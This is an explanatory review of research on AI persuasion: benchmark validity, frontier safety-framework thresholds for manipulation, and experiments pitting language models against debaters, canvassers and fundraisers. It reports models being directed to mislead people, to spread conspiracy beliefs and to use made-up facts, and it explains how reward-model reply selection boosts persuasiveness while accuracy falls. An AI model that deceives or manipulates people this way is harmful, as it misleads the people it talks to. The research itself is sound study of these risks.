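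Models can also refuse without saying so. In one test that asked models to write paragraphs supporting false claims, GPT-5.6 Sol almost never refused openly, but it corrected the claim instead in 64% of its paragraphs. When it did support the claim, it convinced the simulated listener 91% of the time, while the median for all models was 63%. A low score on such a test may therefore reflect good safeguards rather than weak persuasive ability. Developers can distinguish between these explanations by testing a model before its final safety training, as OpenAI did with o1 and o3-mini.

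Some persuasion tests may largely measure general ability. One team gave every model two standard tests, one of knowledge and reasoning and one of following instructions, and compared the scores with the models' persuasion rankings.

| Task | What the score records | Correlation with general ability |
|---|---|---|
| Win a model over to an opinion | Change in its stated support | 0.90 |
| Explain why one argument is better than another | A model judge's comparison with a text by GPT-4 | 0.65 |
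| Persuade a simulated person to eat less meat | Change in stated intention | 0.63 |
| Make a human text more persuasive | Rating by a program trained on human judgements | 0.58 |
| Trick a model into saying a codeword | Whether it says the word unawares | 0.58 |
| Talk a reluctant model into a harmless request | A model judge's rating | 0.50 |
| Con a model out of money | Dollars paid | −0.04 |
| Convince a model of a false claim | Whether it gives the false answer | −0.57 |

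The result for false claims was negative because more capable models declined that task more often. The five tests of ordinary persuasion agreed fairly well (0.56 on average), while the three tests of manipulation, which involve a codeword, money or a false claim, hardly agreed (0.03). With only eight tests, this pattern could be due to chance, and it was not significant after the team corrected for the 18 ways they had grouped the tests.

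Agreement between tests would still not show that they predict how texts affect people. For the task of explaining why one argument is better, the team could compare the model judge's verdicts with 211 human ones, and they agreed 77% of the time. But the people judged which text was more persuasive, and nobody measured whether the texts changed their minds. An earlier review by Dementaviciute and others found that automated methods for scoring arguments agreed strongly with people, but methods for predicting changes in belief or behaviour had mixed results.

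The instructions for model judges help explain the difference. *LLM Can be a Dangerous Persuader* (2025) describes a judge that rates conversations on a five-point scale, where a 3 means that the persuader gives reasoned arguments, responds to concerns and is flexible. A persuader can do this without convincing anyone. Dementaviciute and colleagues adapted the test and recorded whether the simulated listener agreed to the request, but the score still came only from the judge.

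Models' persuasiveness rankings can depend on how the simulated listener is set up. In the test about eating less meat, the same model played one person who was easy to persuade and one who was hard to persuade. The two rankings had a correlation of −0.30, so models that did well with one listener tended to do somewhat worse with the other. In two other tests, replacing the usual listener with a Claude model changed the order less, and the old and new rankings had correlations of 0.77 and 0.83. This suggests that rankings can stay similar when a different model plays the listener, but a person may react differently from both models.

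Length seems to affect rankings less than one might expect. In the test where models rewrite human texts, people tended to rate longer texts higher, and the scoring program was trained on those ratings. Yet removing the effect of length hardly changed the ranking (0.93). This result comes from a single test that compares models rewriting the same texts, so it doesn't show whether length inflates a model's score when evaluators compare it with Reddit users.

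### Thresholds for persuasion and manipulation

OpenAI used its tests to grade models under the Preparedness Framework, its policy for dangerous capabilities. The beta version, from late 2023, covered four categories of risk: cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and model autonomy. Grades in each category ranged from low to critical. Both o1 and o3-mini got a medium grade for persuasion, because their arguments were about as persuasive as human-written text on the same topics but no better than those of the best human writers.

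The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three categories and no longer includes persuasion. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* says the company will deal with persuasion by other means, including the Model Spec (its published rules for how models should behave), limits on using its products for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigations of misuse. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, OpenAI now tracks a capability only if the danger is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or irreversible.

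Persuasion fits some of these criteria badly. The poor agreement between tests suggests that the danger is hard to measure. A shift in public opinion would probably build up over many conversations, and people can change their minds back. But a victim of fraud may never recover her money, and an election result stands even if voters later regret it.

Critics focused on OpenAI's decision to stop tracking persuasion under its Preparedness Framework. Shyam Krishna of the research institute RAND Europe told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI might now see persuasion as a wider problem for society and regulators, or as one for its existing usage rules. The LessWrong post *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* objected that persuasion was not even among the framework's research categories, which cover possible dangers that OpenAI is still learning to assess. Without tracking persuasion, OpenAI may be slow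 to notice if its models become more persuasive.

Five months later, in September 2025, Google DeepMind (2025) did the opposite and added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework. It set a critical capability level, the point at which a model could cause severe harm without extra safeguards. The level covers models that someone could misuse to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviors" in high-stakes situations, according to the definition in Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025). This is narrower than OpenAI's old category, which covered using any kind of content to convince people to change their beliefs or act on them.

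Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) lists harmful manipulation, along with weapons, cybersecurity and AI research, among the areas where severe risks are most likely to arise. In March 2026, Google DeepMind (2026) still called its level for harmful manipulation exploratory, and said that its tests of Gemini 3 Pro built on its studies with people, the nine studies by Akbulut and colleagues. These studies avoid the main weakness of simulated listeners, but paid volunteers discussing an assigned topic are still in a different situation from the targets of real attempts at manipulation.

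Google DeepMind kept harmful manipulation among the misuse risks in its Frontier Safety Framework when it revised the framework in April 2026. The review *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* describes the revision as an improvement overall, but notes that the framework still relies on the company's own judgement, with little accountability to outsiders.

Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, providers of the most capable models also commit to assessing harmful manipulation. Their findings could depend largely on which tests they use. Dementaviciute and colleagues found that the average correlation between different tests' rankings was 0.00 among the five frontier models they compared and 0.35 among the ten smaller ones. They recommend that regulators ask which tasks a developer used, what it told the model to do and how it counted refusals.

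## Experiments that compare language models with human persuaders

Few of the tests developers run can show whether a model changes more minds than a person would. To measure this, researchers randomly assign participants to a model or a human persuader with the same goal, then compare the participants' opinions or behaviour. The result depends on the human persuaders as well as the model, because a volunteer with no reason to try is easier to outperform than a professional who can earn a bonus for succeeding.

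### GPT-4 as a debate opponent

In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) had 900 people take part in short online debates. Each participant debated either another participant or GPT-4. The topics varied in whether people tend to hold weak, moderate or strong opinions about them. Some opponents received personal data about the person they were debating. According to Scimex's *Could ChatGPT be more persuasive than people?*, the data covered gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment and political affiliation. The researchers randomly assigned the opponent, the topic and whether the opponent had the data.

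GPT-4 was most persuasive when it had personal data. The odds that a participant would end up agreeing more with their opponent were then 81.2% higher than in debates with a human (95% confidence interval 26.0% to 160.7%). If half the people who debated a human reached a given level of agreement, about 64% of those who debated GPT-4 would reach it, and if 20% reached it with a human, about 31% would with GPT-4.

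The team also reports that GPT-4 was more persuasive than the human 64.4% of the time, leaving out the pairs of debates in which they were equally persuasive. This is a moderate advantage, since two equally good persuaders would each be more persuasive 50% of the time. Scimex describes GPT-4 as "64% more persuasive", which is a different claim.

Without personal data, the model's advantage was much smaller. The study's preprint, *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models* (2024), reports 21.3% higher odds, a difference that chance could easily explain with only 150 debates in each condition (p = 0.31). Having personal data did not detectably help human opponents.

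GPT-4 with personal data was more persuasive than ordinary people, but the study doesn't establish how much the data helped. The published article at first reported a significant difference between GPT-4 with the data and GPT-4 without it. Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) withdrew that claim in *Author Correction* in September 2026 because of a calculation error. The odds were 48.7% higher with the data, but the confidence interval runs from 2.9% lower to 127.6% higher (p = 0.07). Researchers still disagree about personalisation in general.

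### A quiz with money on both sides

The human debaters in that study had no financial incentive to persuade anyone, so they may not have tried very hard. Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, gave financial incentives to both the human persuaders and the people they tried to persuade. Researchers often cite this study under the name of Philipp Schoenegger, one of its lead authors.

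In the main experiment, 888 people took a ten-question quiz and earned money for correct answers. The questions covered trivia, illusions and forecasts, and each had two possible answers. As they answered, 354 people chatted with a human persuader and 354 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The other 180 worked alone. For each question, the persuader had to argue for either the right or the wrong answer, chosen at random. Human persuaders earned a bonus when the quiz taker gave the answer they were arguing for. Quiz takers knew that their partner could be a person or an AI and might not be helpful.

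| The persuader argued for | Quiz takers who followed Claude | Quiz takers who followed a person | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| The right answer | 88.6% | 85.1% | 3.5 points |
| The wrong answer | 45.7% | 35.4% | 10.3 points |
| Either | 67.5% | 59.9% | 7.6 points |

Each quiz taker faced about five attempts to mislead them, and typically got 2.3 of those questions wrong when the persuader was Claude and 1.8 when it was a human. Many quiz takers would have chosen the right answers without any persuasion. But compared with the group that worked alone, quiz takers were significantly more accurate when Claude argued for the right answer and less accurate when it argued for the wrong one.

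Human persuaders already got 85% of quiz takers to the right answer, which left Claude at most 15 points to gain. Comparing odds instead of percentage points adjusts for this limit. By a rough calculation from the averages, Claude's odds of success were about 1.4 times a person's for right answers and 1.5 times for wrong ones. The larger percentage-point gap for wrong answers therefore doesn't show that Claude is especially good at deception.

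Claude became less persuasive as the quiz went on, while the human persuaders did not. Liu and colleagues suggest that quiz takers learned how unreliable Claude was. The researchers also found that Claude wrote with more conviction than people did, which may explain some of its early success.

The rules barred people from searching the web, which gave Claude one advantage because it had learned many relevant facts in training. A follow-up with DeepSeek v3 had no human persuaders, so it doesn't show directly whether that model would also beat them.

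### An average of zero

In *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models*, Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025) found no overall difference in persuasiveness between language models and people. They searched five databases for experiments, published up to May 2025, that directly compared the two. Of 112 records, seven papers met their criteria, including those on the GPT-4 debates and the quiz experiment. The seven papers had 17,422 participants and provided 12 estimates of the difference.

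The researchers converted each result to Hedges' g, an effect size in standard deviations:

$$g = \left(1 - \frac{3}{4(n_1+n_2)-9}\right)\frac{\bar{x}_{\text{model}} - \bar{x}_{\text{human}}}{s}$$

Here x̄ is a group's average outcome, s is the standard deviation, and the term in brackets is a small correction for the sizes of the two groups, n₁ and n₂. A positive g means the model was more persuasive.

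The combined estimate was 0.02, with a confidence interval from −0.048 to 0.093. On a 0-to-100 scale with a standard deviation of 25, this would put the models half a point ahead of people, with an interval from 1.2 points in favour of people to 2.3 points in favour of the models. The p-value was .530, meaning that an estimate at least this far from zero would occur 53% of the time if the true average difference were zero.

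The studies differed far more than the average suggests. The usual measure of such differences is I², the share of the variation between estimates that goes beyond what sampling error would produce. A common formula is

$$I^2 = \frac{Q-(k-1)}{Q}$$

where k is the number of estimates. To get Q, take each estimate's distance from the average, divide it by the estimate's standard error, square the result, and add up the squares. Suppose one study finds a model 0.2 standard deviations better than people and another finds it 0.2 worse. The average is zero. If both standard errors are 0.1, then Q is 8 and I² is 88%, so the studies almost certainly disagree. If both are 0.2, Q is 2 and I² is only 50%, because chance could explain much more of the gap.

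Hölbling and colleagues found an I² of about 76%. By the formula above, Q was about 46. It would be about 11 if the 12 estimates differed only by chance.

The team tested whether results varied between studies because of the model, the subject, or whether people read one message or had a conversation. None of these made a significant difference by itself, although 12 estimates are too few to rule one out. Together, the three factors accounted for 82% of the variation between studies. Compared with people, models did 0.49 standard deviations worse in single messages than in conversations, and 0.22 worse on politics than on health. Claude 3 models did 0.24 worse than GPT-4 models.

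These explanations are weakly supported. The combined analysis estimates six numbers from only 12 results, and Hölbling and colleagues warn that it may be fitting noise. The analysis also ranks GPT-3 models above GPT-4, their more capable successor. For the quiz experiment, its published coefficients predict a slight advantage for people (0.442 − 0.271 − 0.236 = −0.065), but Claude clearly did better than people.

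The three factors are also hard to separate. Every Claude study used conversations, and every GPT-3 study used single messages. GPT-4 was tested in both formats, but its conversations were about politics and its single messages were about health. The review therefore gives much better evidence that results vary than it does about why they vary.

Whether a language model is more persuasive than a human may depend on the kind of message, even within one subject. In *A comparison of the persuasiveness of human and ChatGPT generated pro-vaccine messages*, readers found the model's messages about side effects or stigma more persuasive, but preferred human messages about the convenience of getting vaccinated.

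### Champion debaters and professional canvassers

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models against much stronger opponents. The paper is a preprint, posted in June 2026 and revised in November. It reports four preregistered experiments with 18,978 conversations, in which 295 people and six models tried to persuade 6,923 other people. The models were Claude Opus 4.1 and 4.6, ChatGPT-4o, GPT-5.4, Grok 4.20 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

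Three of the experiments covered ten proposals for British policy, such as keeping the monarchy or raising the state pension age. Participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100 on three questions, had a typed conversation that usually lasted about 14 minutes, and answered the questions again. Nobody told them whether they were talking to a person or a model. The control group chatted with a model about a non-political topic.

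The human persuaders included ordinary volunteers, winners of a four-round online persuasion tournament, and debaters from world championships. The experts could choose their issues, research them in advance and win bonuses of £1,000. The debaters also had about five practice conversations, though they didn't learn how persuasive they had been. The models were still more persuasive than any of these groups.

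Because success in debating competitions may not prepare someone to change a stranger's mind in private, the team also recruited 19 canvassers from a British fundraising firm. Each had typically held about 10,000 conversations with members of the public. They earned £140 an hour, could win prizes and received the list of issues a week in advance. The canvassers shifted opinions by 6.9 points compared with the control group, and the models shifted them by 5.9 points more than the canvassers did (95% confidence interval 4.3 to 7.5). The canvassers did well by ordinary standards, as a typical static message in Coppock's experiments would move opinions by about 2.5 points on such a scale. This comparison is rough because the experiments differ in many ways.

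In two of the experiments, more participants dropped out after talking to a human than after talking to a model. This could favour the models if the people who left the human groups had been persuaded. To check, the researchers used Lee bounds, a method that removes results from the group with fewer dropouts until both groups have lost the same share. It removes the results that contribute most to the difference between the groups. The models were still more persuasive than the humans after this adjustment.

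### Coaching the people and slowing the models

Hackenburg and colleagues then gave the debaters a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI that had beaten them, review their past results, and see what the AI would have said at key moments. Even with this coaching, the debaters did worse than the models.

The team also tested models that had to write as briefly and slowly as the debaters, whose messages averaged 51 words and took about 92 seconds. A program could delay the replies, but the models often missed the requested length. Each day, the researchers therefore calculated a new target:

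$$\ell_t = \frac{\bar{E} - p_t\bar{M}_t}{1-p_t}$$

Here Ē is the debaters' average length, M̄ₜ is the model's average so far, and pₜ is the share of the planned conversations already completed. If a model had averaged 61 words after 40% of its conversations, its next target would be (51 − 0.4 × 61) ÷ 0.6, or about 44 words. This adjustment matched the model's average length to the debaters', but individual messages could be longer or shorter.

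Under these limits, the coached debaters did about as well as the models. The number of checkable claims fell from about 37 per conversation to about 12. Participants rated the limited models' arguments 11.8 points weaker and reported learning 11.8 points less, but felt only 6.8 points less understood. The limited models seemed more human to them, even though they were less persuasive.

Persuasion was closely correlated with the number of checkable claims across the groups of people and models (R² = 0.89, where 1 would be a perfect fit). After adjusting for the number of claims, the researchers could no longer detect a difference in persuasiveness between models and people. This suggests that the models were more persuasive mainly because they supplied more information in the same conversation.

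The evidence for this explanation is good but not conclusive, because the limits changed speed and length together, and a shorter message also has less room to answer an objection or give an example. More claims don't necessarily leave people better informed. Some models were more accurate on average than the human persuaders, while others were far less accurate.

### Raising money in conversation

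The fourth experiment measured donations to Save the Children instead of opinions. The 18 human persuaders came from AppcoUK, a firm whose team had raised £824,297 for the charity from 22,583 donors between 2016 and 2023. They competed against Claude Opus 4.6, which had instructions to explain concretely what a donation achieves. After about ten minutes of conversation, participants could give the charity any part of a £1 bonus.

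Unlike *Persuasion for Good*, this experiment had a control group. In the June version of the paper, people who talked to Claude gave an average of 17.2 pence more than the control group, and people who talked to a canvasser gave 6.4 pence more. Claude's effect was therefore about 2.7 times the canvassers'. In the November version, it is more than three times.

The ratio is very uncertain because the confidence interval for the canvassers' effect runs from zero to 12.8 pence, and dividing by a number that could be close to zero gives a very unstable result. The difference between Claude's effect and the canvassers' is more reliable, at 10.8 pence, with an interval from 6.4 to 15.1. Claude persuaded more people to give than the canvassers did (by 6 percentage points) and got larger gifts from those who gave.

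Participants also rated Claude higher on seven methods of encouraging donations, such as helping them plan to give and making them expect to regret not giving. Claude had instructions to use only one of the seven. But people who liked a conversation may rate everything about it highly, so these scores don't show which methods worked.

In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues invited all the participants to another survey, typically ten months after conversations with volunteers and debaters and about five months after those with canvassers. The changes in opinion had shrunk substantially, whether a person or a model had caused them. Participants in the donation experiment received a new £1 bonus, and the team could no longer detect any effect on how much they gave. The team had not preregistered this survey.

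### Short written appeals

A model that writes a single post can use much less information. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg, 2026) compared posts by GPT-4.5 with posts by people. The posts were up to 280 characters long and asked for donations to six American cancer charities. Each participant saw three of each kind, without knowing who had written them, and could divide a 10-cent bonus between the charities and themselves.

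In the first experiment, which had 658 participants, the human writers were 16 students with training in behavioural science. On average, each GPT-4.5 post received 14.2% of the bonus and each human post received 12.7%. The second experiment had 642 participants and replaced the students with 164 paid volunteers, who wrote some of their posts for people like themselves and competed for $10 prizes. GPT-4.5 posts received an average of 13.3%, and human posts received 10.5%.

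Both differences were statistically significant but smaller than a third of a cent per post. They also don't show that a charity would raise more money by using GPT-4.5. All six posts competed for the same ten cents, so anything a participant gave to one charity was unavailable to the others. Testing whether total donations would rise would have required showing some people only human posts and others only posts by GPT-4.5.

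Caffier and colleagues also tested posts personalised by age, sex, politics and religion. Regardless of who wrote them, personalised posts raised more than generic ones in the second experiment but not in the first. In both experiments, personalised posts raised more than posts aimed at a different kind of reader.

### Why both results can be right

The table compares the main experiments. All of them used paid online participants.

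| Experiment | Model | Human persuaders | Medium | People to persuade | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salvi and colleagues | GPT-4 | Other participants, no bonus for persuading | Short typed debate | 900 in all, including human opponents | Odds of agreement 81% higher than with a person when GPT-4 had personal data, no clear difference without |
| Liu and colleagues | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Volunteers with a bonus for success | Chat during a quiz | 888 | 67.5% followed Claude, 59.9% followed a person |
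| Hackenburg and colleagues, policy | Six models | Volunteers, tournament winners, champion debaters and canvassers, with cash prizes for the experts | Typed conversation, about 14 minutes | 6,923, including the donation experiment | Models ahead of every group, by 5.9 points against canvassers |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, donations | Claude Opus 4.6 | 18 canvassers on £140 an hour plus prizes | Typed conversation, about 10 minutes | Part of the 6,923 | 10.8 pence more of a £1 bonus with Claude |
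| Caffier and colleagues, first | GPT-4.5 | 16 students trained in behavioural science | Posts of up to 280 characters | 658 | 14.2% of the bonus per post, against 12.7% |
| Caffier and colleagues, second | GPT-4.5 | 164 paid volunteers competing for prizes | Posts of up to 280 characters | 642 | 13.3% of the bonus per post, against 10.5% |

Even if the average difference is zero, models may persuade better than people in some experiments and worse in others, and the high I² in the meta-analysis suggests that they do. One experiment in which models clearly did better would also hardly change the average. If the standard deviation is 25 points, the models' lead over the canvassers is about 0.24 standard deviations, and adding it to the 12 estimates would raise their simple average from 0.02 to about 0.04.

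The studies in the meta-analysis also differed from the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues. Seven of the 12 estimates in the meta-analysis come from single messages, and five involve GPT-3 or GPT-3.5. Hackenburg and colleagues used long conversations and mostly newer models. They told the models to rely on information because earlier research had found this the most effective strategy for changing opinions.

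When Hölbling and colleagues added the studies in order of date, the early ones tended to favour people, while later ones brought the average difference to about zero. Better models may explain the change, but later studies also used conversation more often.

The experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues are therefore better evidence of what a recent model can do in a long typed conversation. The meta-analysis and the donation appeals suggest that it makes little difference whether a model or a person writes a single short message.

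### Does typed chat favour the machine?

Typed conversation suits a language model, which can produce a detailed reply in seconds, while a person has to think and type. Hackenburg and colleagues also disabled copying and pasting, and stopped human persuaders from typing while they waited for a reply. These rules kept people from using AI-generated text, but the team acknowledges that the rules may have slowed them down. In ordinary campaigning, people can prepare answers and paste them in.

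The test with slower models suggests that this objection is largely right about why the models won. Coached debaters could match a model that wrote no faster and at no greater length than they did. The objection is weaker against the result itself, because speed is an advantage in text arguments and a campaign that uses a model has no reason to slow it down.

We can't assume that models would also win in a spoken conversation. Canvassers and debaters usually speak, so typing may have kept them from using their voices and presence. A person can also take in only so many spoken facts in ten minutes. But Hackenburg and colleagues cite large studies in which political messages were only slightly more persuasive on video than in text, and in which skilled listening didn't make video conversations more persuasive. The human persuaders were also strangers, and a friend or a local doctor might do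 better.

The effect of payment is harder to assess. Participants were paid whether they talked to people or models, so payment alone can't explain the models' lead. But it may make people more willing to read long messages full of facts. If the models' advantage depends on those messages, it could shrink among people who are free to stop reading. Participants could end the conversation after their second turn, but they had agreed to take part in a study and were earning about £12 an hour. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, and Simon doubt that success in such studies translates easily into influence outside them, where a model first has to get people to listen.

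## Experiments on what makes a language model persuasive

Comparing models with canvassers or debaters shows how well the models persuade, but not why. To find out why, researchers compare models with one another, or give the same model different training, instructions or information about the listener. Much of this work grew out of a study that used a chatbot to argue with people who believed conspiracy theories.

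### Talking people out of conspiracy theories

Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, suspected that earlier attempts to correct conspiracy beliefs had failed because the corrections were too general. Someone who believes a government staged an attack usually has particular reasons, which a standard fact-check may not address. The team asked people to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and their evidence for it. GPT-4 Turbo then argued against that evidence, while a randomly chosen control group talked to a model about something unrelated.

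Belief in the theory fell by about 20%, and the effect was still there two months later. It appeared even among people with deeply held beliefs, and extended to conspiracy theories that the conversation had not covered. This result partly fills a gap left by Swire-Thompson and colleagues' experiments on the backfire effect, which had not sought out committed conspiracy theorists.

A 20% fall would take someone from 80 to 64 on a scale of 0 to 100, which is still on the believing side. The psychologist Robbie Sutton told Science News, in *Talking to a chatbot may weaken someone’s belief in conspiracy theories*, that most participants still believed the theory afterwards and that the psychological needs behind their belief remained.

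In 2026 *Science* attached an expression of concern to the study. According to Phelan's *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*, the team had not applied its exclusion rules as the article described, and a coding error had added extra rows to the public data. In September 2026 Costello and colleagues released corrected data, in which the main analyses cover 2,044 people instead of 2,190. The reduction in conspiracy belief is still about 20%. Nyhan, who had worked on the backfire effect, told Retraction Watch that he and his students had reproduced the result in two independent experiments (*Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*). Those experiments are stronger support than the corrected analysis, which uses the original participants.

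The model could draw on decades of published rebuttals to famous conspiracy theories. To test whether it could persuade people without them, members of the team ran experiments within days of the attempt to assassinate Donald Trump in July 2024, and shortly after the murder of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. New Atlas' *Purpose-built chatbot debunks conspiracy theories* describes how 1,514 Americans with conspiratorial beliefs about these events discussed their theory with a Google model, read a fact sheet with 15 cited pieces of information, or talked with the model about cats and dogs. Discussing the theory lowered belief by about seven points compared with discussing pets, and was roughly five to seven times as effective as the fact sheet.

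When few facts were known, the model mainly warned against jumping to conclusions and asked people to examine their own evidence. The abstract of the first experiment, *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, also attributes the result to caution, critical thinking and factual rebuttal. After a second attempt on Trump's life two months later, people who had talked to the model about the first attempt had about half the odds of believing that the authorities would hide the truth. A similar follow-up to the Kirk experiment was less conclusive, so it is unclear whether one conversation makes people less likely to believe later conspiracy theories.

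The same method can spread false beliefs. For *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) ran three preregistered experiments in which 2,724 Americans discussed a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a language model. The models could also persuade people that such theories were true.

### Conversation, size and training

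The experiments described so far show that a conversation with a model can change people's minds, but they compare few models. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) compared 19 models on 707 political positions in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, which came before their experiments with debaters and canvassers. Its three studies had 76,977 participants, all adults in the UK. Participants rated their agreement with a position from 0 to 100 before and after exchanging two to ten messages with a model that tried to persuade them. The typical conversation took nine minutes. The control group had no persuasive conversation.

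Some participants read a static 200-word message instead of having a conversation. GPT-4o's message moved opinions by 6.1 points, and a conversation with it moved them by 2.9 points more. For GPT-4.5, the message moved opinions by 6.9 points and the conversation by 3.6 points more. With both models, the conversation was about 50% more persuasive than the message. The exchange itself may not have caused the difference, because a nine-minute conversation also has room for more arguments than a 200-word text. A month later, 36% to 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained.

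Larger models were more persuasive, though only moderately. The researchers measured size by compute, the amount of calculation used in the first stage of training. To separate size from later training, they took openly available models of very different sizes and gave them all the same post-training in ordinary conversation. Among these models, ten times as much compute meant 1.8 more points of persuasion. Across all the models, the increase was about 1.6 points, so the expected gain from multiplying compute by k is

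$$\text{gain} = 1.59 \times \log_{10} k$$

A model with 100 times the compute would gain about 3.2 points, compared with an average of 10.6 for the leading models of the time.

The March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version in a direct comparison, although the two were thought to be the same size. A gain that large would take about 160 times as much compute, according to the formula relating compute to persuasion. The newer GPT-4o was also more persuasive than GPT-4.5 and Grok 3, which were probably much larger. OpenAI's post-training seems to explain the improvement, but outsiders don't know what the company changed. Hackenburg and colleagues found no reliable connection between size and persuasion among models that companies had post-trained in their own ways.

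### How a reward model chooses a reply

Hackenburg and colleagues also tried to make models more persuasive. One method was to train a model to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from their first study, but this produced no detectable gain.

The other method used a reward model, a second language model that scores possible replies. The researchers first trained a version of GPT-4o on 56,283 earlier conversations, along with the opinions people reported, to predict how persuasive a conversation would be from the messages up to any given point. Because the model learned from these outcomes, the researchers didn't have to specify which techniques work.

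Suppose a participant writes that free parking keeps small shops alive. The persuading model doesn't answer straight away. It drafts 12 replies, which might include some figures on how often parking spaces change hands, a story about a baker and a question about where shop staff park. The reward model reads the conversation so far with each draft added and predicts the result. If it predicts a shift of 9 points for the figures, 7 for the story and 4 for the question, and no other draft scores higher, the participant sees only the figures. When the participant answers, the persuading model drafts another 12 replies and the process starts again. In symbols, the chosen reply is number

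$$i^{*} = \arg\max_{1 \le i \le k} R(h, r_i)$$

where h is the conversation so far, the r's are the k drafts, and R is the reward model's prediction. In the second study k was 12 and in the third it was 20, as Hackenburg and colleagues explain in their methods.

Selection of this kind can work even if the predictions are poor. If the drafts' true effects follow a bell curve, and the predictions do too, the expected gain per choice is roughly

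$$\text{gain} = \rho \, s \, m_k$$

Here ρ is the correlation between predicted and true effects, s is the standard deviation of the drafts' true effects, and m is how many standard deviations the best of k random draws lies above the average (about 1.6 for 12 draws and 1.9 for 20). Even with a correlation of 0.3, the method achieves 30% of the gain a perfect judge would. The programs that Tan and colleagues trained on ChangeMyView were often wrong about which of two replies had won a delta, but such a program can still help a persuader who can choose among many drafts at every turn.

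The reward model added 2.3 points to an average effect of 7.3 points in two openly available Llama models. The smaller model has 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and the larger has 405 billion. The reward model raised the smaller model's effect from about 6 points to about 9, which made it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Someone with modest resources could therefore build a fairly persuasive model without depending on a large company or its safeguards.

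The companies' own models gained much less, 0.6 points on an average of 9.8. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that these models write more consistent replies, so the reward model has less to choose from. In the formula above, halving s halves the gain. The abstract reports that post-training increased persuasiveness by "as much as 51%", but the average increase was about 32% for the two Llama models and 6% for the companies' models.

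### Instructions and information

The easiest way to change a model's behaviour is to change its instructions. Hackenburg and colleagues randomly assigned the model a persuasion strategy for each conversation. The basic instruction was to be as persuasive as possible. Others told the model to tell stories, connect the issue with the listener's moral values, use deep canvassing, or supply facts and evidence.

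Asking the model for facts and evidence worked best, moving opinions by 10.6 points compared with 8.3 for the basic instruction. The next-best strategy beat the basic instruction by only 1.4 points. Deep canvassing and moral appeals did worse than the basic instruction, although human canvassers who exchanged stories with voters had reduced prejudice for months. This doesn't show that deep canvassing fails in general, because the canvassers spoke face to face about prejudice, while the model discussed hundreds of policies in text and had no personal experiences to share.

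To see why information helped, the researchers counted the checkable claims in each conversation, a measure they call information density. They used GPT-4o to count the claims, and its results agreed closely with those of professional fact-checkers (a correlation of 0.87). Strategies that produced more claims persuaded more people, and each extra claim was associated with about 0.3 more points of persuasion. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation when told to use information and fewer than 10 otherwise.

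Across all the conditions in the three studies, the number of claims explained 44% of the differences in persuasiveness, and 75% among the models that companies had post-trained. Participants also reported learning more in the more persuasive conversations. The later test with debaters also suggests that the number of claims matters, because limits on the models' speed and length removed most of their claims and their lead.

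But the researchers randomized the instructions but not the number of claims, and a model told to supply evidence may also write more or sound more certain. The reward model added only 1.15 claims per conversation to the Llama models. At 0.3 points per claim, that accounts for about 0.35 of the 2.3 points gained. The reward model may have picked more relevant claims, or it may have learned something that has little to do with claims. The dialogues about the attack on Trump also lowered belief, even though there were few facts to cite at the time.

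People may not weigh all these claims carefully. Under the elaboration likelihood model, a reader can change her mind because she has thought about the evidence or, if she is tired, because there seems to be so much of it. Counting the claims can't show which of these happened.

### The cost in accuracy

A model with access to web search rated the accuracy of 466,769 claims from 0 to 100, and its ratings agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers (0.84). Hackenburg and colleagues count a claim as accurate if it scored above 50, and 81% of the claims did. Accuracy usually fell when persuasiveness rose.

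| Change | Persuasion | Share of claims rated accurate |
|---|---|---|
| Telling GPT-4o (March 2025) to use information | Higher | 62%, against 78% with other instructions |
| Telling GPT-4.5 to use information, second study | Higher | 56%, against 70% |
| Telling GPT-4.5 to use information, third study | Higher | 72%, against 82% |
| Using GPT-4o from March 2025 instead of August 2024 | +3.5 points | −12.5 points |
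| Adding the reward model to Llama | +2.3 points | −2.2 points |
| Training Llama to imitate persuasive conversations | No detectable change | +4.9 points |

Newer models were sometimes less accurate. Claims by GPT-4.5 were inaccurate about 13 percentage points more often than claims by GPT-3.5, which OpenAI released more than two years earlier.

The figures in the table don't show whether the false claims made the model more persuasive, because a model that tries to produce as many claims as possible may run out of good ones. To test whether false claims persuade, the team told the largest Llama to use made-up information. The share of its claims that were inaccurate was 2.5 percentage points higher than when it was told to use ordinary information. It was also 0.7 points less persuasive, but that difference was not significant. Across all conditions, inaccurate claims didn't predict persuasion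 after the team adjusted for the total number of claims.

Inaccuracy therefore looks more like a by-product of persuasion than its cause, but the test was weak because the instruction to invent things barely changed the share of false claims. False claims may still persuade people. If a false claim persuades just as well as a true one, as it may when people can't tell the two apart, adjusting for the total number of claims will hide its effect.

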